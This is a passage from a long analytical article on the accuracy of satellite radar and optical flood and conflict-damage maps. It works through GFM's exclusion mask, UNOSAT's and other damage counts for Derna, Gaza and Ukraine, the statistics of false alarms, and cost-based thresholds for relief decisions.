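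The wording also changed between reports. UNDP described about 2.3 million people as exposed to the floodwater. ReliefWeb's *Cyclone Ditwah Joint Rapid Needs Assessment* (2025) gives the same total, and the same numbers of children and older people, but describes them as "impacted". Such figures influence who gets aid, yet Landwehr, Dasgupta and Waske (2024), in *Towards robust validation strategies for EO flood maps*, complain that people often treat the accuracy of flood maps as a formality.

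### How radar finds water

The largest automatic system of this kind is Global Flood Monitoring (GFM), a Copernicus service that processes the images the Sentinel-1 radar satellites routinely take over land. GFM normally delivers a map within eight hours of the image, according to a review by its developers, *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* (Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, 2025).

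The satellite sends microwaves down at a slant. Calm water reflects them onward like a mirror, so almost nothing returns and the water looks dark in the image. Soil and grass are rough compared with the 5.5-centimetre wavelength and scatter some of the signal back.

Three separate programs search each image for flooded pixels, which are 20 metres across. One applies a brightness threshold, one looks for connected dark regions, and one checks whether a pixel is darker than expected for the time of year. A pixel counts as flooded if at least two of the programs classify it that way. The service then excludes water that is normally there, using a separate map for each month made from images taken between 2017 and 2021.

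Finally, it blanks out the places where radar can't distinguish water from land. According to EODC's *GFM Product Output Layers*, this "exclusion mask" covers dense forest, radar shadow, ground at least 10 metres above the nearest drainage, and dry surfaces that look dark in more than 70% of past images. It also covers any pixel with more than a 35% probability of being built-up, which removes most of a dense town. Nobody has assessed these blank pixels, but an agency that lays its list of homes over the flood layer without also loading the mask will count the town centre as dry.

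### False alarms, hidden water and missed peaks

Smooth tarmac and sand reflect microwaves away from the satellite just as water does, and a steep hillside can put the ground behind it in radar shadow, where no signal arrives. The mask excludes most of these areas because they look dark all year. Temporary changes are harder to exclude. Wagner and colleagues report false floods on farmland, where growing crops and ploughing alter the echo, and in deserts, probably because the sand moves. Frost and wet snow also make the ground look dark to radar. During the floods in the Netherlands in January 2024, meadows began to freeze, and nobody could tell from the radar which dark patches were water and which were ice.

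Tree canopy absorbs or scatters the signal before it reaches the water. Between buildings, water can make the image brighter, because the signal bounces off the water onto a wall and from there back to the satellite. A program that flags dark pixels as flooded misses such a street, while one that flags bright pixels can include dry areas, because dry walls also give strong echoes. *ALTIS* (2026), which tested a method for estimating flood damage to individual properties in Houston after Hurricane Harvey, found that nearly 30% of the pixels flagged from changes in brightness alone were false alarms, mostly in built-up areas.

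GFM's designers unintentionally made it miss more water. Because few radar images show any flood, they worried most about false alarms and filtered out isolated pixels, but the filter also removed small, scattered floods. To save money, the service also discards one of the two radar channels that Sentinel-1 records. In Malawi in 2022, the discarded channel showed more of the water beneath tall grass and crops.

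Then there is the timing. If a flood lasts less than the interval between satellite passes, and starts at a random moment, then

chance of an image during the flood = duration of the flood ÷ interval between passes

With two satellites working, Sentinel-1 passes over Europe every one to three days and over most land outside its priority regions every six to twelve days. A one-day flash flood therefore has a 50% chance of appearing in an image where passes are two days apart, and a 10% chance where they are ten days apart. One satellite failed in December 2021, and its replacement restored two-satellite coverage only during 2025 (*EuroFlood*, 2026).

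Wagner and colleagues checked whether GFM had detected 104 floods listed in a global disaster alert system from a period when only one satellite was working. GFM detected 73 and had no image for 10. It missed the other 21, most likely because the satellite passed at the wrong time. In Europe it detected 19 of 20. All the floods it failed to detect were small or medium-sized.

### Accuracy in open country and in towns

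GFM has an official accuracy target, expressed as the critical success index (CSI):

CSI = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

The index, which computer vision papers call intersection over union, excludes dry land that the map correctly marks as dry, so a map that shows no flooding scores zero. The target is 70%, which a map with equal precision and recall reaches when both are about 82%.

In the 2025 assessment, published in July 2026, the Joint Research Centre reported scores of 72.7% to 89.1% for ten of twelve floods. Coastal Ecuador scored 63.4% and central Ireland 67.0%. These are good results for software that runs without supervision, but the test is narrow. For the 2023 round, the Joint Research Centre described comparing GFM with a more careful, manually corrected reading of the same Sentinel-1 images, leaving out every pixel in the exclusion mask. If the 2025 round used the same method, GFM could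 have missed a flood that filled a dense town centre, or one that drained before the satellite arrived, without lowering its score.

Wagner and colleagues also report that an older version of GFM had a CSI of 43.7% for flooded land in a harder test, on about 55,000 points around the world. GeoVille, a company involved in the evaluation, gives an overall accuracy of 95.5% for a global sample of that size, which again shows how much dry land inflates overall accuracy. In April 2025, GFM adopted new post-processing that Seewald, Pasik and colleagues (2025) found raised the CSI by 6.3% on average.

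*Evaluating Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring* (Garg, He and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison covering 20 floods, found that GFM did well on large floods and worse on small, local ones. Many of the errors came from the map of normal water. If that map omits a seasonal lake, GFM marks the lake as a flood every year, and if it includes a floodplain, GFM removes real floods there. In the 2025 assessment, the map of normal water scored between 31% and 53% in northern Togo, eastern India and northern Thailand.

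*Fully Convolutional Neural Network for Rapid Flood Segmentation* (Nemni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes UNOSAT's own software for finding floods in radar images. The best version found 92% of flooded pixels with a precision of 91%, compared with 84% and 62% for an automatic brightness threshold. These overall scores don't separate streets from fields. UNITAR, UNOSAT's parent body, describes its rapid mapping as semi-automated, with analysts still doing many tasks.

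The best figures for towns come from *Urban Flood Observations* (Mukherjee, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). People outlined by hand all the visible water in 215 optical satellite scenes of built-up areas, taken from 14 floods at 3 metres per pixel. The researchers then scored two existing 10-metre products on scenes from the same day, and their own model on floods it had not trained on.

| Product | Scenes | Precision | Recall | CSI |
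|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA IMPACT model, Sentinel-1 radar | 42 | 86% | 46% | 44% |
| Google's Dynamic World, Sentinel-2 optical | 31 | 86% | 52% | 48% |
| The researchers' model, 3-metre optical | 215 | 87% | 87% | 77% |

The radar model missed more than half of the visible water in these towns. Sharper images help a great deal, though the third model's score fell to 46% in Beira in Mozambique and 54% in Germany's Ahr valley. All three scores are probably higher than the models would achieve in a real response. Mukherjee and colleagues chose clear scenes with obvious water, and they had to drop many floods because the sky cleared only after the water had gone. The outlines also include permanent rivers and lakes, which are easier to find than water in an alley.

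*Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) compares an optical model with 30-metre pixels against GFM on 19 floods. The CSI was 52% on cropland and 4% in built-up areas. GFM blanks out dense towns, so the reference contained little urban water for the model to match. The 4% therefore shows that neither map is much use in built-up areas, but it doesn't measure how much water the optical model missed there.

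### From water to damage

Even a perfect outline would only show where water had been. What it did to a house depends first on depth. Twenty centimetres in the yard may never cross the doorstep, while a metre indoors soaks the wiring, plaster and furniture. Duration matters because materials go on absorbing water: a concrete frame can stand in it for weeks, but walls of unfired mud brick may soften and collapse. Speed matters most for the structure, since the pressure of moving water on a wall is roughly

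pressure = ½ × density of water × speed²

Floodwater moving at half a metre per second pushes on each square metre with a force of 125 newtons, about the weight of a 13-kilogram load. At 5 metres per second the force is a hundred times as great, about the weight of a 1.3-tonne load, not counting the impact of cars and tree trunks the water carries.

Mappers can estimate flood depth by subtracting the height of the ground from the height of the water surface, which they usually take from where the water's edge meets the terrain. *EuroFlood* gives access to a European archive of these depth maps, made from Sentinel-1 images. The method also extends the water into masked areas that lie below the estimated surface, so it can fill in part of a town that the radar couldn't map. But an error of half a metre in the terrain height can change whether a living room appears flooded, and a single radar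 image shows neither how fast the water moved nor how long it stayed.

A damage map made from overhead images can also miss flood damage. A house that stood in a metre of water for a week may need new floors, wiring and plaster, but its roof will look the same as before. As noted earlier, models trained on xBD may mark such a house as damaged only because of the water around it, in which case the damage map only shows where the flood was.

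### Derna and a slower flood

Dams above the Libyan city of Derna failed during Storm Daniel in September 2023. A Red Cross official quoted by News24 (2023) described a wave seven metres high that "wiped out buildings". If the flooded area matches the damaged area in any flood, it should in this one.

UNOSAT mapped Derna from an optical image taken on 13 September. Its *Flood impact assessment in Derna City, East Province, Libya* counts 2,217 buildings that appeared to have been "exposed to rushing floodwaters". A companion map, *Flood impact assessment in Derna City centre, East Province, Libya* (2023), labels the same 2,217 "affected". Both carry a warning that nobody had validated them in the field. Within days, a report by the International Organization for Migration gave 2,217 as the number of buildings destroyed, according to The Libya Observer.

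Malay Mail's *State media* (2023) reported that a Libyan government team counted 891 buildings completely destroyed, 211 partly damaged and 398 submerged in mud. If all of these stood inside UNOSAT's outline, the water destroyed about 40% of the buildings it reached and harmed 68% in some way. Calling all the flooded buildings "destroyed" therefore overstated the number destroyed by a factor of about 2.5, even in a flood this violent. A check of roofs would most easily miss the 398 buildings in mud. IMPACT Initiatives (2023) warned that mud and debris entering homes still standing could contaminate water and spread disease.

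UNDP's *Satellite view*, an assessment of the same storm, classified nearly 80% of buildings in the coastal town of Susah as "damaged or destroyed" before ground checks were complete. The government's count for Derna was about a quarter of the city's buildings. Susah is smaller, and the flood may have covered more of it, but a share that high is reason to ask whether exposed buildings were counted as damaged.

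In Sri Lanka, over 60% of the exposed people lived in Colombo and Gampaha, two low-lying districts where rivers largely spread over flat ground. Even if every damaged home in the country had stood in floodwater, fewer than 8% of flooded buildings would have been damaged or destroyed. Some of the worst damage was probably in the highlands, where landslides can bury houses outside any flood outline. A multiplier derived from Derna would have overstated Sri Lanka's losses several times over.

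### Counting people inside the outline

Suppose that a flood reaches 3,000 homes in a town, with four people in each. The water stays below the floor in 1,800 homes, ruins the interior of 900, and leaves the other 300 unsafe to enter. The agency has a radar map with the 86% precision and 46% recall that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in towns. For simplicity, assume that these rates also apply to homes, whatever the depth of the water.

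| What the agency counts | Homes | People | Damaged homes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All homes the water reached | 3,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| All homes inside the radar outline | about 1,600 | about 6,400 | about 550 |
| Damaged homes only | 1,200 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Homes unsafe to enter | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |

Counting everyone the water reached gives two and a half times the number of people with damaged homes, and ten times the number who need somewhere else to live. The radar outline gives a total of 6,400, which is closer to the number with damaged homes, but only because two errors partly cancel. The map misses most of the flooded homes, and the agency then treats every home inside the outline as damaged. An order for repair kits based on that total would be a third too large, yet more than half of the damaged homes would be outside the area where teams handed out the kits.

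Interviews can confirm that an area has damage without showing how much. In its follow-up in Sri Lanka, UNDP interviewed 510 local officials, business leaders and community representatives, and 95% reported damage to homes, transport or other infrastructure in their area. A respondent would count towards that figure whether their village had one broken bridge or 300 ruined houses.

Inspectors could estimate the number of damaged homes by visiting a random sample of the flooded ones. In the example, if they visited 200 of the 3,000 flooded homes and found damage in 80, they could estimate the total at 1,200, give or take about 200. The sample would have to include homes outside the radar outline, because more than half of the flooded homes are there.

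## How damage in war zones is checked when nobody can inspect it

In a war, inspectors often can't visit even a random sample of buildings. Ten months into a ceasefire in Gaza, UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had reports of demolitions at schools and other UN sites in areas under Israeli military control, but it couldn't verify them because it had no access, according to Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026).

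Inspectors may not be able to confirm each building's condition for years. In the meantime, analysts read new images of the same buildings every few months, and researchers compare those readings with radar data. Researchers also test their damage-detection programs on peacetime images, where any war damage the programs report must be a false alarm. These checks can catch many errors, but they cannot detect damage hidden under an intact roof, such as a cracked column.

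### The main counts in Gaza and Ukraine

UNOSAT's analysts have examined images of the whole Gaza Strip by eye since October 2023. For the July 2025 map, UNOSAT (2025) compared the newest image with 15 earlier sets, going back to May 2023. UNOSAT uses four damage grades. "Destroyed" and "possibly damaged" mean much the same as in the IWG-SEM guidelines, though "possibly damaged" also covers buildings that stand among damaged ones. The two grades in between are "severely damaged", which means the roof or another part has collapsed, and "moderately damaged", which means the roof is damaged and there is a lot of debris around the building.

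In the latest count, which uses data up to 16 June 2026, the Palestinian statistics bureau reported 201,290 damaged buildings in Gaza, or 82% of the total, including 134,422 that were destroyed (Altawell, 2026, *82% of Gaza buildings damaged in Israeli genocide, Palestinian statistics agency says*). The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, gives the same percentage and date and credits UNOSAT (*Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 2 September 2026*, 2026).

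The main radar series comes from Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025), who later estimated the damage in Venezuela. Their paper, *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, describes a method designed for a long war. It uses coherence, a measure of how similar two radar echoes are. They paired each wartime image with up to 25 images from before the war and averaged the coherence of the pairs, then did the same for a pre-war image from the same season. A pixel counts as damaged if its average has dropped past a fixed limit and is more than two standard deviations below its peacetime level. A building counts as damaged if damaged pixels cover at least 99% of its footprint. The series gives a new reading about once a week, within hours of each image, while UNOSAT's surveys took about a month to appear.

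UNDP's *GeoAI for Damage Assessment* (2025) describes an attempt to map damage faster than by hand and in more detail than radar allows. UNDP staff outlined 2,239 destroyed and undestroyed areas on a satellite image from October 2024 and used them to tune an existing image model. They then ran the model on an image from 25 January 2025, a few days into an earlier ceasefire.

| Source | Latest images | What counts | Buildings | Share of all buildings | Total number of buildings assumed |
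|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNOSAT | June 2026 | Any of four grades | 201,290 | 82% | About 245,000 |
| Scher and Van Den Hoek | October 2024 | Unusual loss of coherence | 191,263 | 58% | 330,079 |
| UNDP | January 2025 | Destroyed | 89,892 | 54% | About 166,000 |

The percentages are hard to compare because the sources use different totals for the number of buildings in Gaza (last column). The totals differ by a factor of two because the sources drew or bought different building footprints. In early September 2024, the radar series had marked 175,691 buildings and UNOSAT 163,778, but these were 53% of the radar series' building list and about two-thirds of UNOSAT's. UNOSAT doesn't publish its footprints, so outsiders can't resolve the difference.

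Nobody has surveyed all of Ukraine the way UNOSAT surveyed Gaza. A single set of high-resolution images of the whole country would cost more than $13 million, according to *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024). UNOSAT mapped individual towns instead, and the labels that researchers use for testing date mostly from March to September 2022. National maps rely on free radar images. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for making such maps, which was trained on UNOSAT's labels. The team that built it includes a member of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

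### How the pixel-wise t-test works

Ballinger's method is simple, and anyone can run it. It uses only the strength of the Sentinel-1 radar echo, not its phase. A standing building usually returns an echo of similar strength on every pass. If the building collapses, the average strength settles at a new level.

The program first collects all the images of a pixel from the 12 months before the war. This reference period shows how much the echo normally varies with rain and season. It then collects the images from a short window after the date of interest, one or two months long, and compares the two averages:

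t = |mean after − mean before| ÷ √(variance before ÷ images before + variance after ÷ images after)

Suppose a pixel appears in 30 images from before the war and five from after it, and its average echo falls by 2 decibels. If the echo's standard deviation is 1 decibel, t is 2 ÷ √(1/30 + 1/5), or about 4.1. In a field where the standard deviation is 4 decibels, the same fall gives a t of only 1.0. An echo that normally varies more must therefore change by a larger amount to pass the test.

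The program calculates four such values for each pixel, from different orbits and radar channels, and keeps the largest. This helps it catch a broken wall that is visible from only one side, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each value for an intact pixel had an independent 1% chance of being too high, the largest would be too high about 4% of the time.

Ballinger chose the cut-off by comparing the results with UNOSAT's labels and looking for a good balance between precision and recall. The best value for Ukraine was 1.63. A user who applies the method to a new country without labels has to use a cut-off chosen elsewhere, but this is a smaller problem than a trained model has. Ballinger cites a deep-learning model for Syria whose score, the chance of ranking a damaged building above an intact one, fell from 0.87 to 0.58 in Raqqa when its training data came only from Aleppo. The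 t-test scored 0.77 there with no training.

The software's page, PyPI's *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, gives newer results for 23 places. These are some of them.

| Place and date of UNOSAT's labels | Share of buildings labelled damaged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, May 2024 | 57% | 70% | 88% |
| Mariupol, May 2022 | 31% | 61% | 86% |
| Bucha, March 2022 | 1.6% | 98% | 57% |
| Kharkiv, June 2022 | 0.9% | 30% | 28% |
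| Kramatorsk, July 2022 | 0.2% | 12% | 6% |
| Melitopol, August 2022 | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |

The method works best where destruction is widespread. In Kramatorsk and Melitopol, where UNOSAT had labelled about one building in 450, it was nearly useless for single buildings. Bucha is an exception, perhaps because a few large buildings dominate the result. Ballinger's original study weighted its scores by building area, and the newer ones seem to do the same.

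Results for areas are better. Across 500-metre grid cells, the average t-value and the number of buildings, with an adjustment for each city, explained 63% of the variation in damage (measured on a logarithmic scale). Ballinger recommends using the method to choose where people should look more closely and says a person must always be involved in high-stakes decisions.

### What agreement with UNOSAT measures

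All of these scores compare one remote assessment with another. UNOSAT's labels come from analysts looking at roofs in satellite images. Nobody has checked the labels in the field, so they are not "ground truth", although UNDP says future experiments can treat them that way.

Scher and Van Den Hoek cite a study of one earthquake in which UNOSAT's analysts missed 26.8% of the damage. If they missed as much in Gaza, they would find about 73 of every 100 damaged buildings. The radar series detected 86.2% of UNOSAT's damage labels in the places where radar works, or about 63 of those 73. There is no evidence of whether it detected the other 27, so its true recall could be anywhere from roughly 63%, if it detected none of them, to 90%, if it detected them all. Bombs probably do more visible damage to roofs than earthquakes do, so analysts may have missed less in Gaza, which would narrow the range.

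The radar method detected 86.2% of UNOSAT's damage labels. The study's abstract gives this figure as 92.5%, but the results section shows that 92.5% is the overall agreement, which is the average of the 86.2% recall and a specificity of 98.8%. Including places where vegetation or sparse building makes radar unreliable lowered recall to 74.8%. Recall was 45% for the survey of 15 October 2023, at the start of the war, when an agency planning aid would have needed high recall most.

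The researchers measured specificity by running the program on pre-war images of the places UNOSAT later labelled. It raised false alarms at 1.2% of them. This gave the researchers an undamaged reference without entering Gaza. But the pre-war images contain no collapsed buildings, so the test can't measure how often the program marks an intact house as damaged because the block next door has fallen. The radar data have a nominal resolution of 80 metres, enough to take in several houses.

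Ballinger tested for false alarms in wartime, using buildings that UNOSAT had not marked as damaged. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the t-test marked more than a third of the area of these buildings in Gaza as damaged. Some of the gap between 1.2% and a third must come from differences between the two methods, but much of it probably comes from the choice of false-alarm test.

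The false alarms also cluster around real damage. Across the 12 cities in Ballinger's original study, half of them were within 31 metres of a building UNOSAT had labelled as damaged, and 27% were within 10 metres. The pixels may be too coarse, since 26% of the buildings were smaller than one pixel. Rubble may have changed the radar echo around an intact house. Or the house may have had damaged walls that the analysts couldn't see, in which case the label was wrong. Someone would have to visit the building to determine which explanation is correct.

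Timing makes more cases doubtful. An earlier version of the Ukrainian study, *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024), criticises Ballinger for treating every unlabelled building as intact, because shells may have hit some of them after UNOSAT's image was taken. The t-test uses images from up to two months after that date, so damage it correctly detects can be counted as a false alarm.

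UNDP's model has a similar problem with its reference data. Its precision of 85% and recall of 88% were measured on a fifth of the samples that UNDP's own staff had drawn on the October image. Nobody scored it building by building on the January image used for the published count. UNDP points out that its total of 89,892 destroyed buildings is close to UNOSAT's figure of about 87,700 destroyed or severely damaged ones, but as in Venezuela, similar totals don't show that the two sources marked the same buildings.

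### How errors build up over a long war

After an earthquake, a program usually compares one image from before with one from after. In a war it makes the comparison again with every new image, and each one is another chance to mark an intact building by mistake. If the program never removes a mark and its errors are independent, then

share of intact buildings marked = 1 − (1 − false alarm rate)^(number of dates)

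With a false alarm rate of 1% per image, an intact building has about a 21% chance (1 − 0.99²⁴) of being wrongly marked as damaged at least once across 24 dates. In a city with 100,000 intact buildings, the map would end up showing more than 21,000 of them as damaged. Each new image would wrongly add up to 1,000 buildings, even if the fighting had stopped.

A false alarm rate of 1% is plausible. LMU's *Using public satellite imagery* describes a radar method that gives each pixel a p-value, the probability that ordinary variation alone would produce a change at least that large. A user who marks every pixel with a p-value below 0.01 sets a false alarm rate of 1% per image.

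False alarms matter when monitoring ceasefires, a use that Scher and Van Den Hoek suggest for their series. During the six-day truce of November 2023, new detections of damaged buildings fell by 78% from an average of 2,300 a day. They attribute the remaining detections to fighting between the radar image of 22 November and the start of the truce two days later. That is plausible, but false alarms would look the same in the data. Before anyone treats a few hundred new detections as a breach of a ceasefire, they should know how many the program adds in a week without fighting.

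A simple remedy is to wait for confirmation. Scher and Van Den Hoek's rule for retrospective maps requires a second detection within the following month. With four images in that month, the 21% in the example falls to less than 1%. Waiting delays the result, and about a fifth of their first detections were still unconfirmed after 31 days. The rule also reduces only random errors. In their peacetime test, the program marked houses whose owners had finished the roof or added solar panels since the reference images, and a change like that causes the same false detection every time.

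The published agreement figures were calculated without the confirmation rule. The peacetime test seems to have accumulated alarms over nine radar images, compared with 61 for the war. By the last survey date, 1.75% of locations in the test had a false alarm. If the alarms were independent, this would rise to about 11% over 61 images. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the repeat alarms would come from the same new roofs.

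A map that records buildings only as "damaged" or "undamaged" can't show when a damaged building is hit again. UNOSAT's maps can, because they grade how severe the damage is, and those grades show a large change over a year.

| Grade | 8 July 2025 | 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 102,067 | 134,422 |
| Severely damaged | 17,421 | 13,848 |
| Moderately or possibly damaged | 73,324 | 53,020 |
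| Total | 192,812 | 201,290 |

The total number of damaged buildings rose by only 4%, but the number destroyed rose by 32%. At least 20,000 of the newly destroyed buildings must already have been on the map with a lower damage grade. An agency that followed only the total would have ordered far too little shelter.

Some of this damage happened after the shooting had largely stopped. According to OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 29 July 2026* (2026), UNOSAT's figure for the share of structures damaged rose from 81% on 11 October 2025 to 82% the following June. Global Issues reports that the number of destroyed structures grew by 9%, or roughly 11,000, during the same ceasefire. Bulldozers, explosives and the collapse of weakened buildings could all have contributed, and an overhead image taken months later may show the same bare plot in each case.

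Clearance also makes damage harder to identify. An analyst who compared a cleared plot only with last month's image would see no change, which is one reason to keep comparing with images from before the war. The radar series also uses a prewar baseline, so a military post built on the ruins doesn't register as new damage. The t-test is run afresh each time without carrying over earlier detections, so false alarms don't accumulate. But if a new structure returns an echo about as strong as the old one, the destroyed building could disappear from the map.

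Tents and rubble can make intact buildings look damaged. A camp in the yard of an intact school changes the radar echo of every pixel that covers both the camp and the school, and debris bulldozed against a sound house may lead UNOSAT to grade the house "possibly damaged". In wars that have already lasted years, the reference period may include destruction, which Ballinger thinks is why the t-test did worse in Syria and Iraq.

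### Withheld images and restricted maps

UNOSAT's method depends on companies selling sharp images, which they may stop doing during a war. In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, news organisations used commercial images to report damage that governments hadn't disclosed, much of it photographed by Planet Labs. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the supply was interrupted on 6 March. Planet had restricted access at the US government's request, and later restored images from 9 March onwards, according to Israel National News.

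Governments can't easily block access to the radar alternative, because Europe publishes Sentinel-1 data for everyone. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduced a version of Ballinger's t-test for Iran and the Gulf in response to the restrictions. The lack of sharp images increases demand for the radar map, but it also prevents anyone from making the labels needed to set the cut-off for a new country or to measure the error there.

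Relief agencies may restrict damage maps because attackers could use them. A map showing which clinics, warehouses and bridges still stand could help an attacker choose targets, and an air force can use a recent one to see which of its strikes missed. An agency can reduce the danger by giving building-level data only to the staff who plan routes and repairs, and publishing totals by district or waiting some weeks before releasing the rest. But fewer people can then find mistakes in the data. For example, residents may know that a house marked as destroyed is still standing, but they would never see the entry.

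### Reconstruction costs and disputed figures

Fixed weights are used to convert damage counts into estimates of financial loss. To estimate lost housing, UNOSAT (2025) counts all the homes in a destroyed or severely damaged building, up to half of those in a moderately damaged one and up to 20% of those in a possibly damaged one. If every structure on the July 2025 map had held one home, the upper limits would give about 147,000 lost homes. "Possibly damaged" structures make up 16% of the structures but only 4% of that total, so errors in this most doubtful grade have little effect on the estimate. But mistaking a moderately damaged block for a severely damaged one doubles its contribution at these limits.

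The World Bank, the UN and the European Union put physical damage in Gaza up to October 2025 at $35.2 billion, about half of it in housing, and the cost of recovery at $71.4 billion (UN, 2026). They combined remote sensing with data verified on the ground, and they call for detailed inspections before recovery is planned sector by sector. Qehaja reports that in southern Lebanon, where access was also limited, UNDP used images and AI to estimate building damage at $1.38 billion by 29 April 2026, counting only visible damage.

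Journalists used the radar series early in the Gaza war because they couldn't enter the territory. In March 2024, Undark's *In Gaza, Satellites Show 157,200 Damaged or Destroyed Buildings* reported the researchers' estimate. UNOSAT's survey of 29 February had counted about 96,000 buildings in the three damage grades it published at the time. Nearly half of the gap closed when UNOSAT later added the "possibly damaged" grade to its old surveys, which raised the February figure to about 124,000. Until then, a reader could have concluded that one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

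That change also caused confusion. When UNOSAT first included the new grade, in April 2024, its published total rose by 39% in a month. In the corrected record, which uses the same grades throughout, the rise between those two surveys is about 4%. Most of the published increase therefore came from the change in grading, and it would have been wrong to quote it as a surge in bombing.

A dispute later that spring was also about damage grades. UNRWA said that more than half of Gaza's buildings had been completely destroyed and attributed the figure to UNOSAT, but UNOSAT had reported that 55% were destroyed or damaged. Israel National News reported that Israeli data listed about 36,000 structures as damaged beyond repair. UNOSAT's count of destroyed buildings at the time was also about 36,000.

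Legal claims need more than a count of damaged buildings, since a court may have to know when a building fell, what hit it and who controlled the area. Barthelme, Scher and colleagues (2026) note in *InSAR+* that UNOSAT's surveys usually date damage only to within an interval of two or three months, and they are testing whether radar can narrow this further. Neither the surveys nor radar can reliably distinguish an airstrike from a controlled demolition, so investigators turn to other evidence. After the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, for example, reporters matched satellite images with video and eyewitness material, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

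### The ground survey that began in 2026

Inspectors eventually reached part of Gaza. In January 2026, a Palestinian reconstruction body, the Arab and International Organization to Construct in Palestine (AIOCP), began a housing survey with 60 field teams and 120 engineers. AIOCP's *Integrated National Damage Assessment System* (2026) describes the work up to 31 March. Staff had first mapped more than 275,000 buildings from aerial images with 10-centimetre resolution, taken in the first week of the war. The engineers grade each building and each home inside it, and residents can look up the result and respond.

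The grades depend on the condition of the structure, which the satellite maps don't show. "Minor" covers damage to doors, windows and finishes, while "severe" means damage to columns, beams, slabs or load-bearing walls. The teams also divide the totally damaged buildings into those levelled to the ground, those that have left no trace, and those that are unstable and need removal. The last group is the most useful for testing UNOSAT's recall, because an unstable block can still have its roof, so analysts working from satellite images may miss it.

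Nobody appears to have published a building-by-building comparison between this survey and any of the satellite maps. A fair comparison would match each inspection with the UNOSAT image closest to it in time, since a building may have been bulldozed between the two. It would also leave out minor damage, which satellites can't be expected to show. Even then, the result might not apply to the whole of Gaza, because debris, unexploded munitions and security measures kept the teams out of some places, which may well be the worst hit. In Rafah, the southernmost governorate, the survey's statistics come from aerial images alone, so both sides of a comparison there would rely on overhead images.

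## What false alarms and missed damage cost relief

Even a perfect ground survey can only measure a map's recall and precision. Whether those figures are good enough for a particular job depends on what the relief agency, or the people it serves, would lose from each kind of error. An engineer may waste an hour checking a false alarm, but someone may die if the map misses a collapsed building.

### When to act on an uncertain building

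Suppose that a building has a probability *p* of being damaged, and an agency has to decide whether to act on it, for example by sending a team. Call the cost of a false alarm C_F and the cost of missed damage C_M. If the agency acts, the building turns out to be undamaged with probability 1 − p, so the average cost of error is (1 − p) × C_F. If the agency does nothing, the average cost is p × C_M. Acting is the better choice when

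p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives p × (C_F + C_M) > C_F, so the agency should act when

p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If both errors do equal harm, the agency should act on any building that is more likely damaged than not. If missed damage does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the agency should act on any building with more than a 10% chance of damage. C_M, the harm from missed damage, includes only what acting would have prevented. A collapsed house whose occupants are safe with relatives therefore has a low C_M for a rescue team and a high one for a housing programme.

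Suppose a town has 10,000 homes, 1,000 of them damaged, and a damage map has a recall of 43% and a specificity of 94%. These rates come from the study of Turkish health facilities described earlier and are only illustrative.

| | Damaged | Undamaged | Total | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as damaged | 430 | 540 | 970 | 44% |
| Unmarked | 570 | 8,460 | 9,030 | 6% |

If the agency knows only whether the map marked a home, every home has a probability of either 44% or 6%. The next table gives the weighted total of errors under three policies, counting each false alarm as 1.

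| Cost of one missed damaged home | Threshold for acting | Act on no homes | Act on marked homes | Act on every home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | **1,000** | 1,110 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 17% | 5,000 | **3,390** | 9,000 |
| 30 | 3% | 30,000 | 17,640 | **9,000** |

Following the map is the cheapest policy only when missed damage costs between about 1.3 and 15 times as much as a false alarm. Below that range, the agency needs more evidence before acting, even on a home marked as damaged. Above it, the agency should go to every home, marked or not. A more accurate map would widen the range in both directions.

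### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 30% of the buildings given a 30% chance of damage are damaged. Suppose a model gives each building in a group a 20% chance of damage, but only 5% of them are damaged. An agency with a threshold of 10% would visit them all, and 19 of every 20 visits would be false alarms.

Many damage scores aren't probabilities at all. The fraction of a footprint that HASTE marks as damaged, for example, measures area. Even a score that starts out as a probability can be far too high if the model learned from a sample with more damage than the town, as UNOSAT's tuned version of SKAI does. If damaged buildings look the same in the sample and the town, a simple correction exists. It uses odds, the probability of damage divided by the probability of no damage:

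corrected odds = odds from the model × (odds of damage in the town ÷ odds of damage in the sample)

If half the buildings in the sample were damaged, compared with 10% in the town, a score of 50% becomes a 10% probability of damage, and a score of 90% becomes a 50% probability. To make this adjustment, the agency has to know roughly how much of the town is damaged, which is often what it wanted the map to show.

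A safer method is to check a random sample of buildings, add up the errors at each possible cut-off, weighted by how much harm each kind does, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), a paper on a program that flags malicious edits, found that a cut-off chosen by testing gave a lower total than the one from the formula, which suggests that the program's scores weren't calibrated. When a false alarm was given more than 30 times the weight of a missed malicious edit, the best cut-off was 1, which made the program useless for telling good edits from bad.

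Developers usually choose the cut-off before any relief agency sees the map, and they rarely base it on how much each kind of error would harm the agency's work. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* uses a cut-off of 0.655 to reach a target precision of 90%, which gives a recall of 46.5%. If the tool's scores were calibrated, this cut-off would suit a user for whom a false alarm is nearly twice as harmful as missed damage. That may be right for a journalist, who would have to retract a false report, but it is wrong for a rescue team. Users can change the tool's cut-off.

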